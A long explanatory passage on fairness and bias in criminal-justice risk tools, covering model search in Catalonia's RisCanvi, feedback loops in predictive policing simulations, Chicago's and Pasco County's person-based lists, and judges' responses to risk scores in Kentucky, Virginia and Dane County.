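A developer can also change the training data, such as by relabelling some records or giving them more weight, but the result can look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which resampling the data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity. When the researchers checked against data from an audit study, a disparity of about 10% remained. Criminal justice has no equivalent check, because researchers cannot send matched pairs of fictitious offenders through the courts.

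### Searching among equally accurate models

For most prediction problems, many models are about equally accurate, but some have smaller gaps in error rates between groups. A developer who looks for those models may be able to reduce the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The best test of this idea so far in criminal justice concerns RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. It uses 43 indicators to estimate whether someone leaving prison will return to serve a new sentence within five years, and staff use it when advising on parole and prison conditions. An outside audit in 2024 found that it missed many reoffenders and had different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners.

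Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules for labelling outcomes into a program. Staff had been labelling outcomes by hand, which was slow and prone to error. They used the program to label 17,542 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They then built simple scorecards, like the Public Safety Assessment's, in which progress in prison could never raise a person's score. Starting from the best scorecards, they searched for models with similar training error, within one percentage point, that had the smallest gaps between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

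They found 78 such models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The search reduced the largest gap in error rates between any two groups to 5 percentage points. Any two models gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on roughly 70% of people. For the rest, mostly people near the threshold, the prediction depended on which model the developers chose.

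When the 78 models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose counting the prisoner as low risk if any model rates them that way. They see this as an automatic appeal, since prisoners can't see the scoring rules and so can't argue that an equally good model would have rated them low risk.

| Tested on 2019 releases | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
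|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Scorecard without fairness search | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest risk among the 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

The new policy is clearly fairer between groups than RisCanvi, but it also flags far more people. Among the 1,881, it would correctly flag about 290 more of those who returned to prison and wrongly flag about 300 more of those who did not. Both tools are right about 71% of the time, so the choice depends on which error is worse. A prisoner who would not reoffend might prefer RisCanvi, despite its wider gaps between groups.

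The scorecard in the middle row was built without any search for fairness and already had small gaps in 2019, so most of the improvement over RisCanvi came from something other than the search, probably better data and a different threshold. The search made a bigger difference on the training data, where it reduced the largest gap in false positive rates from 30 points to 14. That is still far above 5 points, so the 2019 result may not hold in later years or other countries.

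The lowest-risk rule, which always takes the lowest score, seemed to help. Compared with a single ordinary scorecard, it would make about 200 fewer wrong flags and miss about 80 more people who returned to prison. Some of that gain could come just from flagging fewer people. The training data for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended, which pushed the models towards flagging too many people, and taking the lowest score works against that.

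Checking error rates for only a few groups can also miss differences among smaller ones. Wu and colleagues note that surveys may record 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. Combining them gives 840 groups, and many would contain too few people to measure an error rate.

### Legal limits on treating groups differently

Separate thresholds by race are the remedy most likely to be illegal. If a court detained white defendants above a 50% risk and Black defendants above 60%, it would treat two people with the same 55% risk differently because of race. Wu and colleagues call this a violation of individual fairness, the idea behind many American anti-discrimination laws. American judges apply their strictest test to government decisions that classify people by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair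 Admissions v. Harvard*, so a court system would have great difficulty defending racial thresholds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. In Britain, a threshold based on race would probably count as direct discrimination, which the Equality Act 2010 rarely allows.

Sex is easier to defend, at least in American criminal justice, as the *Loomis* ruling and PATTERN's separate cut-offs show.

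The law on fairness penalties is less settled. The developer uses race to train the model, but the court does not need to know a defendant's race to apply it. Some lawyers think this could still count as illegal affirmative action. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that it should not, because these methods don't classify individuals and because they remove bias that the model has added. The second argument depends on their finding that models amplify bias in the data, so the defence would be weaker if a court decided that a model merely reproduced an existing disparity.

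Searching among equally accurate models carries the least legal risk, because the same indicators, weights and threshold apply to everyone. Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argue that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. Otherwise a company might avoid liability by never looking for one.

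## Whether forecasts amplify past enforcement

The remedies for unequal error rates assume a fixed set of records, but place-based tools don't have one because where officers go affects which crimes they discover. Officers patrol a street because of a forecast, what they find there enters the data, and the data shape the next forecast. Critics say this feedback loop amplifies past enforcement, so that a neighbourhood police once watched too closely gets more patrols every year. A weaker criticism is that forecasts only reflect past enforcement and leave a biased force about as biased as it was. Supporters answer that forecasts still improve on current practice, since a sergeant using a density map can create the same loop.

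### Drug arrests in Oakland

A simulation made the feedback loop famous. In *To predict and serve* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published formula to the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010, and predicted where drug crime would occur in 2011. To judge the predictions independently of police data, they mapped drug use by combining census data with a national survey.

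The survey suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where police had recorded about 200 times as many as elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The formula chose much the same places. Its patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about one and a half times the white rate. According to a summary from the American Mathematical Society, estimated drug use was similar in all these groups, and slightly higher among white people.

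This result can be explained without a feedback loop, because the formula copied the pattern in the arrests and Oakland's police were already sending officers to those areas. Isaac told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that such software mostly served to validate decisions the police had already made, which is the claim that forecasts reflect past enforcement.

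To test whether forecasts amplify past enforcement, Lum and Isaac reran the simulation and added extra arrests wherever the formula had sent patrols. The formula then predicted more and more crime in those places.

One objection is that the survey estimates where drug users live, but police may arrest them elsewhere. Lum's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. That seems reasonable for a rough map, though people also carry drugs around. HRDAG adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map, because extra arrests in targeted places would distort even data that started out representative. This is true if extra patrols find extra crime. The simulation assumes they do, and can't show how much more they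 find.

### The urn model

Danielle Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used mathematics to work out when such a loop runs out of control. They imagined one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. An area with 60% of the records therefore gets about 60% of the patrols.
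2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

These assumptions favor the police, because the officer has no prejudice, finds crime at the true rate in both areas, and doesn't rush to whichever area has the most records.

If the areas have equal crime rates but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, A's share of patrols settles at a level that depends partly on luck and averages 60%, with no tendency to drift towards an even split. The officer sees more crime in A only because they spend more days there, so no one could tell from the data that the crime rates are equal. In this case the forecast reflects past enforcement but on average doesn't amplify it.

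The result changes when crime rates differ. If A has a crime rate of 10% and B has a rate of 11%, B should get about 52% of the patrols. When patrols are evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. B then gets 52.4% of the patrols and produces 54.8% of the next records. Even with 90% of the patrols, B would produce 90.8% of the new records. Its share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

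The proof is about the long run, and the pace depends on the gap between the crime rates. If a force redrew its map once a year using only the previous year's discovered incidents, the ratio of B's patrols to A's would grow by 10% a year, and B would need about 23 years to go from half of the patrols to 90%. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get there within four years. The urn is slower still because it keeps every old record. The 10% and 11% example therefore isn't a forecast of what a police force would see in its first few years.

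### Adding residents' reports

Real crime data also include reported incidents, which come in regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight of w and reported ones a weight of 1 − w. If w is 0.8, an area with an officer produces 80% of its records through discovery and 20% through reports. An area without an officer produces only the 20% that comes from reports.

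The patrols stop shifting when A's share of the patrols equals its share of the new records. If the crime rates are a in area A and b in area B, and b is higher, this happens at:

A's share of patrols = v − √(v² − (1 − w)a / (w(b − a)))

where v = ½ + (1 − w)(a + b) / (2w(b − a))

In this example, the crime rate is 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B, so A has a third of the crime, and w is 0.8.

- v = 0.5 + (0.2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.875
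- The term after v² is (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25
- A's share = 0.875 − √(0.766 − 0.25) = 0.157

A has 33% of the crime but ends up with about 16% of the patrols. If A starts with a third of the patrols, matching its share of crime, it adds 0.053 discovered and 0.04 reported incidents a day, while B adds 0.213 and 0.08. A's share of the new records is then only 24%, so its patrols fall, which lowers its discoveries further. Reports keep coming at the same rate, which stops the fall at about 16%.

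The same formula gives very different results as the weight changes:

| Weight on discovered incidents | A's share of patrols (A has 33% of the crime) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 1 | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reports weaken the feedback loop without removing it. But the table also supports the defenders' main reply, that PredPol relied mostly on victims' reports of property crime and left out drug offences. If crimes that officers discover get only a fifth of the weight, A loses less than two percentage points. The distortion also nearly disappears in the example of 10% and 11%, where equal weights give A 46% of the patrols when it should get 48%.

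How well the reply holds up depends on which data a force put into the software. Some departments used it for drug crime, as described earlier, and for those crimes the weight on discovery is probably close to 1. The urn model also assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes, which was far from true in Bogotá.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested which assumptions matter most by simulating an aftershock model that picks 50 squares a day to patrol and is retrained on the recorded crimes. The simulation covered 105 combinations of assumptions. Crimes in or near a patrolled square were recorded 80% to 100% of the time, and crimes elsewhere 20% to 50% of the time. A measure of how unevenly the model targeted districts rose on average from 0.7% to 21.5%. The recording rate outside the patrolled squares accounted for 69% of the differences between combinations,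 and the rate inside them for about 5%. The feedback loop weakened when more crimes in unpatrolled places were recorded, which agrees with the urn model. But every combination assumed a much higher recording rate in patrolled squares, so the study can't show what happens with offences that victims nearly always report, such as car theft.

### A correction that throws records away

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the software's data without changing the software. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, they should discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second.

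In the example, let x be A's share of the patrols. In A, the officer discovers crime at a rate of 0.2x and the force keeps a share 1 − x of those incidents, so it records 0.2x(1 − x). In B, the officer discovers crime at a rate of 0.4(1 − x) and the force keeps a share x, so it records 0.4x(1 − x). The records always show twice as much crime in B as in A, however the patrols are split. Instead of deleting incidents, a force could keep them all and give each one less weight the more often police visit the area, as survey researchers do with groups they have interviewed too heavily. Incidents that residents report from an area where no officer is present should count in full.

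In one test of the fix on the Oakland data, they compared the region with the most recorded drug incidents (609) with a randomly chosen region that had 7. Estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high in the first region, so it should have received 61% of the patrols. When the urn model used only discovered incidents, it sent every patrol there. Adding reported incidents at equal weight brought the share closer to the right figure, and the fix brought it to about 61%.

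Their results with PredPol's own formula were less clear. Over 300 simulated years, with the model retrained on the past 180 days of data, the uncorrected version varied widely from run to run. The corrected version fluctuated noisily around the right share.

To use the correction, a force must know whether each incident came from an officer or a resident and how often it patrols each area. The correction also can't repair unequal discovery. If officers search people in one area more aggressively, they will find more crime per visit there, and filtering by the number of visits won't remove the excess. Ensign and colleagues say their solution may fail when discovery and reporting no longer track crime. They also assume that an area with a third of the crime should get a third of the patrols, but a commander who believes in hot spots policing may deliberately send more officers to the worst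 streets.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The founders of PredPol answered these simulations with field data. The Markup's *does predictive police technology contribute to bias* (2020) describes a 2018 study in which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler used the randomised Los Angeles trial described earlier to compare the racial make-up of arrests on days when officers had the software's map and days when they had an analyst's map. They found no significant difference. Officers made somewhat more arrests in the software's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime.

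This is the only randomised evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that the software quickly made arrests much more unequal. But the trial compared the software with human analysts, not with an unbiased patrol. If the analysts also concentrated patrols on Black and Latino neighbourhoods, equal results would mean that the software was as biased as they were. The founders' own figures for Indianapolis make that plausible.

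The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues point out that it didn't measure how patrols became concentrated after long use. Because the two maps alternated in the same police divisions, crimes that officers found on either kind of day went into the same database, so a loop that began on software days would have affected the analysts' maps too.

The comparison could also have missed changes in how officers treated people. Officers may be more suspicious of people on a street they know is a predicted hot spot, but because the two maps looked identical, this would have happened equally on both kinds of day. Officers also spent only about half an hour a day in the boxes, which can't have produced many arrests, so a modest difference in arrests might not have been statistically significant. The comparison didn't include stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

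### 300 simulated days in Baltimore

A simulation should compare forecasts with existing practice, as supporters do. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's aftershock model with density maps built from one month or one year of crimes. They simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019, using crimes that Baltimore police had recorded. Each day the model distributed officers among neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The detected crimes were added to the data for the next day's forecast.

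They tested eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assault, and data with or without residents' reports. They ran each setting 20 times.

Averaged over the 300 days, the aftershock model detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in patrols relative to crime in six settings, and it spread patrols most evenly between neighbourhoods in six. This is the best support so far for the "improves" claim, but much of the improvement came from using more data. In tests across several reporting rates, the model detected 27.5% more crime than the one-month map but only 4.6% more than the one-year map. A force could get most of the gain by using a year of data in its density map instead of a month.

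The advantage also shrank with time. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. The table gives the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew:

| Number of settings (of 8) in which inequality grew | Aftershock model | One-month density map | One-year density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
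| Racial gap in average share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing is fairer at first but amplifies bias faster, and could end up worse. Their comparison with the one-year map strongly supports this, since inequality between neighbourhoods grew more than twice as fast under the aftershock model. But they say the one-month map is closer to how police do hot spots policing, and the evidence from that comparison is mixed. When they varied the reporting rate, the growth rates of inequality between neighbourhoods under the aftershock model and the one-month map were within about 10% of each other. How fast racial gaps grew depended too much on the reporting rate to support a general conclusion.

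The direction of the bias, which was the most unexpected result, depended on which crimes were in the data. With all crimes included, the aftershock model drifted towards white neighbourhoods and sent places such as Mount Vernon and Canton more officers than their share of crime warranted. With only aggravated assault, it drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and nearly all the places that received too many officers were Black. The likely reason is that white neighbourhoods had a larger share of Baltimore's total crime than of its assaults. Black neighbourhoods still received more policing on average in most runs. In several settings the racial gap narrowed for a while, because the drift was in the opposite direction to the starting gap. Semsar and colleagues expect the gap would have widened again in the other direction if the simulation had run longer.

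Several assumptions limit what the simulation can show about the real city. It used one reporting rate, 40%, for every neighbourhood and type of crime, so it leaves out the unequal reporting that skewed the Bogotá forecasts. It also assumed that patrols deter no crime. If they prevent some, officers will find less crime where they go most often, which should weaken the loop. The 50% chance of detection was a neutral guess made without good estimates, and it looks much too high, since few patrol officers come across half of the burglaries in their area. A lower figure would probably slow the loop. Finally, the simulation treated recorded crime as all crime, so it can show how a forecast departs from police records but not how far those records had already departed from actual crime.

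### Whether the bias comes from the data or the model

The Baltimore results suggest that the data and the model both matter, because one model changed direction when the data changed, and models differed in how they treated the same data. In 2022, Adriane Chapman and colleagues had argued that the model itself was the cause. According to Semsar and colleagues, Chapman's team ran PredPol's formula for 48 days on three sets of crimes: one scattered at random, one mostly random with two hot spots, and one from real records. Each day police went to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots formed even when crime was evenly spread at the start, which Chapman's team blamed on the formula's assumption that one crime makes another nearby more likely.

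That assumption does make the model respond to chance clusters. But any method that must choose ten areas will choose ten, however little they differ, so the concentration may come from the limited number of patrols. Chapman's team also tried to break the feedback loop by giving the model fresh random crimes, and no hot spots formed. As Semsar and colleagues point out, this test changed the data but not the model, so the result is evidence against the explanation it was meant to support. The result fits the urn model better, in which two identical areas can end up with very different levels of patrol because of early luck.

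*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) also finds that the direction of bias varies, based on simulations of two cities. Barman and Barman trained a program to imitate the locations of recorded crimes, used its output to place 60 simulated officers, and compared how often the officers would have detected crimes in Black and white areas. In Baltimore, the detection rate in Black areas was 0.95 times the rate in white areas in 2017, 0.08 times in 2018 and more than 15,000 times in 2019. In Chicago, it was 0.22 times in 2022.

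The 2019 figure is not very worrying. It is so large because the rate for white areas was close to zero, and the average difference between the two rates was only 1.6 percentage points. When Barman and Barman varied their assumptions using the 2019 data, the run with the same number of officers and the same detection radius gave a ratio of about 0.08, reversing the disparity. That check may have covered fewer months, but such a reversal is stronger evidence that the method is unstable than of anything about Baltimore. They attribute the disparities partly to a feedback loop, but their study did not include one, because they retrained the program each month on the real crime records and not on what the simulated officers had found. They leave repeated rounds to future work. At most, the study supports the claim that forecasts reflect past enforcement, not that they amplify it, and what a forecast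 reflects can change from year to year.

A related study by Barman, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *fase*, does include a loop. They distributed 60 patrol units over 25 areas of Baltimore, requiring areas with mostly minority residents to get the same average number of units as the others, within 5%, and retrained the model on the detected crimes over six rounds. Patrols stayed almost equal throughout, but a gap of about 3.5 percentage points in detection rates remained. They present this as a limit of fairness rules that apply only to patrols. The warning is fair, because the program can keep the averages equal and still concentrate most units in a few areas within each group. But the gap was about the same size in every round, including the first, so the loop neither created nor widened it.

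### Which claim each study supports

| Study | Claim it supports | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | Reflects, for drug arrests | Assumes that extra patrols find extra crime |
| Ensign and colleagues, urn model | Amplifies, when most data are discovered incidents | Says little about how fast |
| She and colleagues, 105 combinations | Amplifies | Gives patrolled squares a large recording advantage |
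| Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, Los Angeles | Reflects: no detectable change from analysts | Could not see a loop |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | Improves on density maps at first; both amplify | One reporting rate, no deterrence |
| Chapman and colleagues | Amplifies chance differences | Cannot separate the model from the limit on patrols |
| Barman and Barman, two cities | Reflects, unstably | Has no loop |
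| Barman and colleagues, equal patrols | Reflects: the gap persists but doesn't grow | Six rounds, one city |

The claims are compatible, since a tool can be more accurate than last month's density map while using the same skewed records and slowly making them more skewed. Forecasts of drug crime probably amplify past enforcement, because nearly all the data come from where officers look. The feedback loop is probably weak for burglary and car theft, where unequal reporting is the larger concern.

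All the evidence for amplification comes from equations and simulations, because nobody has published a measurement of the feedback loop in a working police force. A force could measure it, but would have to mark each incident as reported or discovered, log where officers went, and send a small share of patrols to places chosen at random. Comparing what officers find on the random patrols with what they find on the predicted ones would show how much of the forecast crime depends on officers being present.

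## What happens after a person or place is flagged

The harm from a wrong forecast depends largely on how officials respond to it. If software wrongly marks a park as dangerous, the city might install lights there, or officers might search the teenagers who use it. Renée Cummings drew a similar contrast at the National Academies workshop between better lighting, which carries little risk, and harassment and unconstitutional searches, which carry a lot. Andrew Ferguson argued at the same workshop that police should not count a forecast as part of their grounds for stopping somebody. If they did, a mistake about one street would count toward the grounds for stopping anyone who walked down it.

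When a forecast flags a person, the response can range from an offer of help to a longer prison sentence. Two American police forces promised prevention but mostly gave the people they flagged extra police attention.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, the Chicago police piloted the first version of a model that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had written to help prevent shootings. This version estimated a person's chance of being murdered from two indicators, both based on whom the police had arrested together. A person had a first-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if they had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with a later victim.

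The program counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the formula gave odds thousands of times those of the general public. This was probably an artifact of the curve's shape, so the developers capped the score at "500+".

Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff adjusted the selection based on their own intelligence information and sent out 426 names in March 2013, with almost no instructions for district commanders. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list at home, or to make contact if they saw them.

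Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Because the police would not choose people for the list at random, the researchers compared those on it with the many people headquarters had left off despite equally high scores. They weighted the unlisted group to match the listed one on age, race, arrests and past contact with police, and compared the two over the following year.

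| Outcome within a year | Listed people compared with similar unlisted people |
|---|---|
| Any recorded contact with police | 1.39 times as likely |
| Being shot | 0.80 times (could be chance) |
| Being murdered | 1.04 times (could be chance) |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 times (could be chance) |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely |

The list brought people more police contact but no measurable protection. The study could easily have missed a benefit, because its margin of error for the effect on being shot runs from about a 60% reduction to a 75% increase. The rise in arrests for shootings is also uncertain, because it is based on only nine listed people and five in the matched group.

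The extra contact with officers didn't explain those arrests. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for possible suspects. If that is why these people were arrested, the list may have helped to solve shootings. But a later check of the model could count these arrests as correct predictions, although the list had helped to produce them.

A high relative risk can still mean a low absolute risk. The people on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as residents without a criminal record, yet only three of the 426 were among the city's 405 homicide victims that year. Saunders and colleagues report the developers' claim that a later version did much better, and that 29% of the top 400 people on it were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

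The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the list had grown to include everyone arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Someone arrested for speeding could have a risk score, while a person who had been shot but never arrested did not, because the police had no identification number for victims. The model counted arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019.

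The police used the scores for enforcement as well as prevention. Some people received a "custom notification" meant to connect them with social services, but a person who had received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest. Commanders could use a score as one reason to put someone in a programme for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports, and any officer could look them up. One district commander told the inspectors that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16% were confirmed gang members in the police department's own data.

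Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants. When it announced the decision that August, it still did not have a copy of the algorithm from the institute.

### Pasco County's visits

In Pasco County, Florida, the response was much harsher and the formula cruder. Sheriff Chris Nocco took office in 2011 and promised to find likely offenders before they acted. *Pasco's sheriff created a futuristic program to stop crime before it happens*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, describes the scoring. People got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they missed court, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or a victim. Every three months a computer produced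 a pool of names, and analysts picked about 100 of them by hand.

Deputies then visited the people on the list. They made more than 12,500 checks in five years on almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer.

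When families would not cooperate, deputies looked for minor violations, according to Royce Rodgers, a former corporal who was suing the sheriff's office. They measured grass with a tape measure and wrote tickets for missing house numbers. Rodgers's team once saw a teenager smoking a cigarette inside the home of a boy on the list. The boys wouldn't come out, so the team arrested the listed boy's father. Prosecutors dropped the charges. Of the 21 families who spoke to the reporters, three had no complaint about the visits, and two of those parents were glad of the help.

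The sheriff's office said that objective data reduced bias, and it cited a fall in burglaries and thefts. But the Times found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), a spokeswoman said in 2022 that the programme tried to connect past offenders with resources. That is hard to reconcile with the programme's manual, according to which the strategy would "have no impact" unless offenders felt pressure.

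The Institute for Justice, a law firm that brings civil liberties cases, sued in 2021 on behalf of four residents. Three of them were not on the list themselves but had children who were. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case that August, and in 2023 the sheriff's office told the court that it was phasing out the list. The office settled in December 2024, just before the trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the firm's own account, reports that the sheriff admitted deputies had violated the Constitution in three ways, by going beyond what any visitor may do at someone's door, interfering with family relationships and denying the residents due process. The firm also obtained an email in which a deputy said the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison". A sheriffs' insurance fund would pay the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles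 Predictive Policing Case*.

Nobody appears to have published how many of the listed people went on to offend, so the false positive rate is unknown. Even an accurate forecast would not have entitled deputies to commit the three violations. Pasco is overwhelmingly white, and the Times found no sign that the programme singled out people by race, so a comparison of error rates between racial groups might well have shown no problem.

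### What judges did in Kentucky and Virginia

In court, a judge sees the risk score and can ignore it. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money unless the judge gave a reason to do otherwise. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases.

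Kentucky judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. If they had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying, but only 29% were. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased. If the scores had mainly helped judges tell risky defendants from safe ones, the state could have released a few more people without those increases. Instead, Kentucky seems to have made the usual tradeoff, releasing more people and getting more missed hearings and crime.

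From 2002, courts across Virginia scored people convicted of drug and property felonies so that judges could divert the lowest-risk quarter of those bound for prison to alternatives. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded by giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But the state jailed no fewer people, and the study detected no gain in public safety.

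Part of the reason is that judges had different aims from those the tool was built to serve. Judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency, although it raises the risk score. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, following every recommendation would have sent fewer people to prison but given young defendants longer sentences. A judge who rejects that trade-off hasn't necessarily misjudged anyone's risk. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier research may have overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

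### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare courts over time, so other changes could have affected the results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, largely removes that problem. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor checklist described earlier, for people at their first hearing after an arrest. The case number determined whether the judge saw the assessment. The first analysis, by Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues (2023), covered 1,891 cases.

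Seeing the scores made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what arrestees did afterwards. The scores may have made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and stricter for men deemed risky. The scores had little effect on racial differences.

In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael, D. James Greiner and colleagues used the same trial to compare the judge's decisions with and without the PSA, and the PSA's recommendations applied automatically. They counted a decision as wrong if it required cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it, or released someone without cash bail who then missed court or committed a crime. The PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and automatically following its recommendations or those of a large language model would have been worse.

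This is the best evidence on whether a score helps a judge, and it is disappointing for supporters of the tools. But it comes from one county with fewer than 2,000 cases, where the judge already released most people without cash bail, so the scores had limited room to help. A court that detains many low-risk people might gain more. In a large Texas county, CarlyWill Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers found that releases without cash bail rose and detention fell as soon as judges began to receive scores. Violent crime before trial did not rise, although other crime may have risen slightly.

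### When overrides widen or narrow racial gaps

Kentucky law recommended release for defendants whom the risk assessment tool scored as moderate risk. A 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override this recommendation and require cash bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

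Overrides also affected the gap because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in mixed urban ones, so white defendants statewide benefited more from the reform. Once Stevenson allowed for different regional trends, the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention, though some of its supporters had hoped it would narrow them.

In Dane County, by contrast, following the PSA's recommendations would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on non-white arrestees more often than on white ones, so a judge who overrode them could narrow the gap. Whether overrides help or hurt therefore depends on both the judge and the tool, and a court can find out only by recording every override and the defendant's race.

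### The case against unaided judgement

Supporters of the tools can fairly answer that judges were making mistakes long before they had risk scores. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, where a federal judge found that local judges had rejected pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from different treatment of people with the same risk of misconduct.

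In Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, detention followed risk scores only loosely. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that the county held 13,965 people for their whole pretrial period. Nearly 40% of them had one of the two lowest scores for risk of missing court, while about 10% of the people released had one of the two highest. Some of the low scorers may have faced serious charges or had another case pending, so a low score doesn't prove that the judge was wrong to detain them. But probably not all of these roughly 5,500 people needed to be in jail.

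The strongest evidence for the tools comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict who would miss court, using age, current charge and past record but not race. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% whom the program rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then missed court.

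In the researchers' simulation, a court that followed the program could have cut missed court dates and crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Even half that reduction in jailing would spare many thousands of people from jail. The researchers also found that the program could achieve such gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

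*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) defends these tools against the worry that they increase detention and racial disparities. Comparing a tool with current practice is the right test, but a simulated comparison also depends on what would have happened if the people judges detained had been released.

### The people whose outcomes nobody sees

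As with the pretrial tools discussed earlier, the data contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. If judges detain the defendants who look most dangerous in the courtroom, the defendants they release will be safer than their records suggest. A program trained on these data could wrongly predict that everyone with the same record is safe.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing lenient and strict judges who get similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of those released miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 15 of those released miss court.

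1. Start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Let the program detain the 10 with the highest scores. Suppose 6 of them had missed court.
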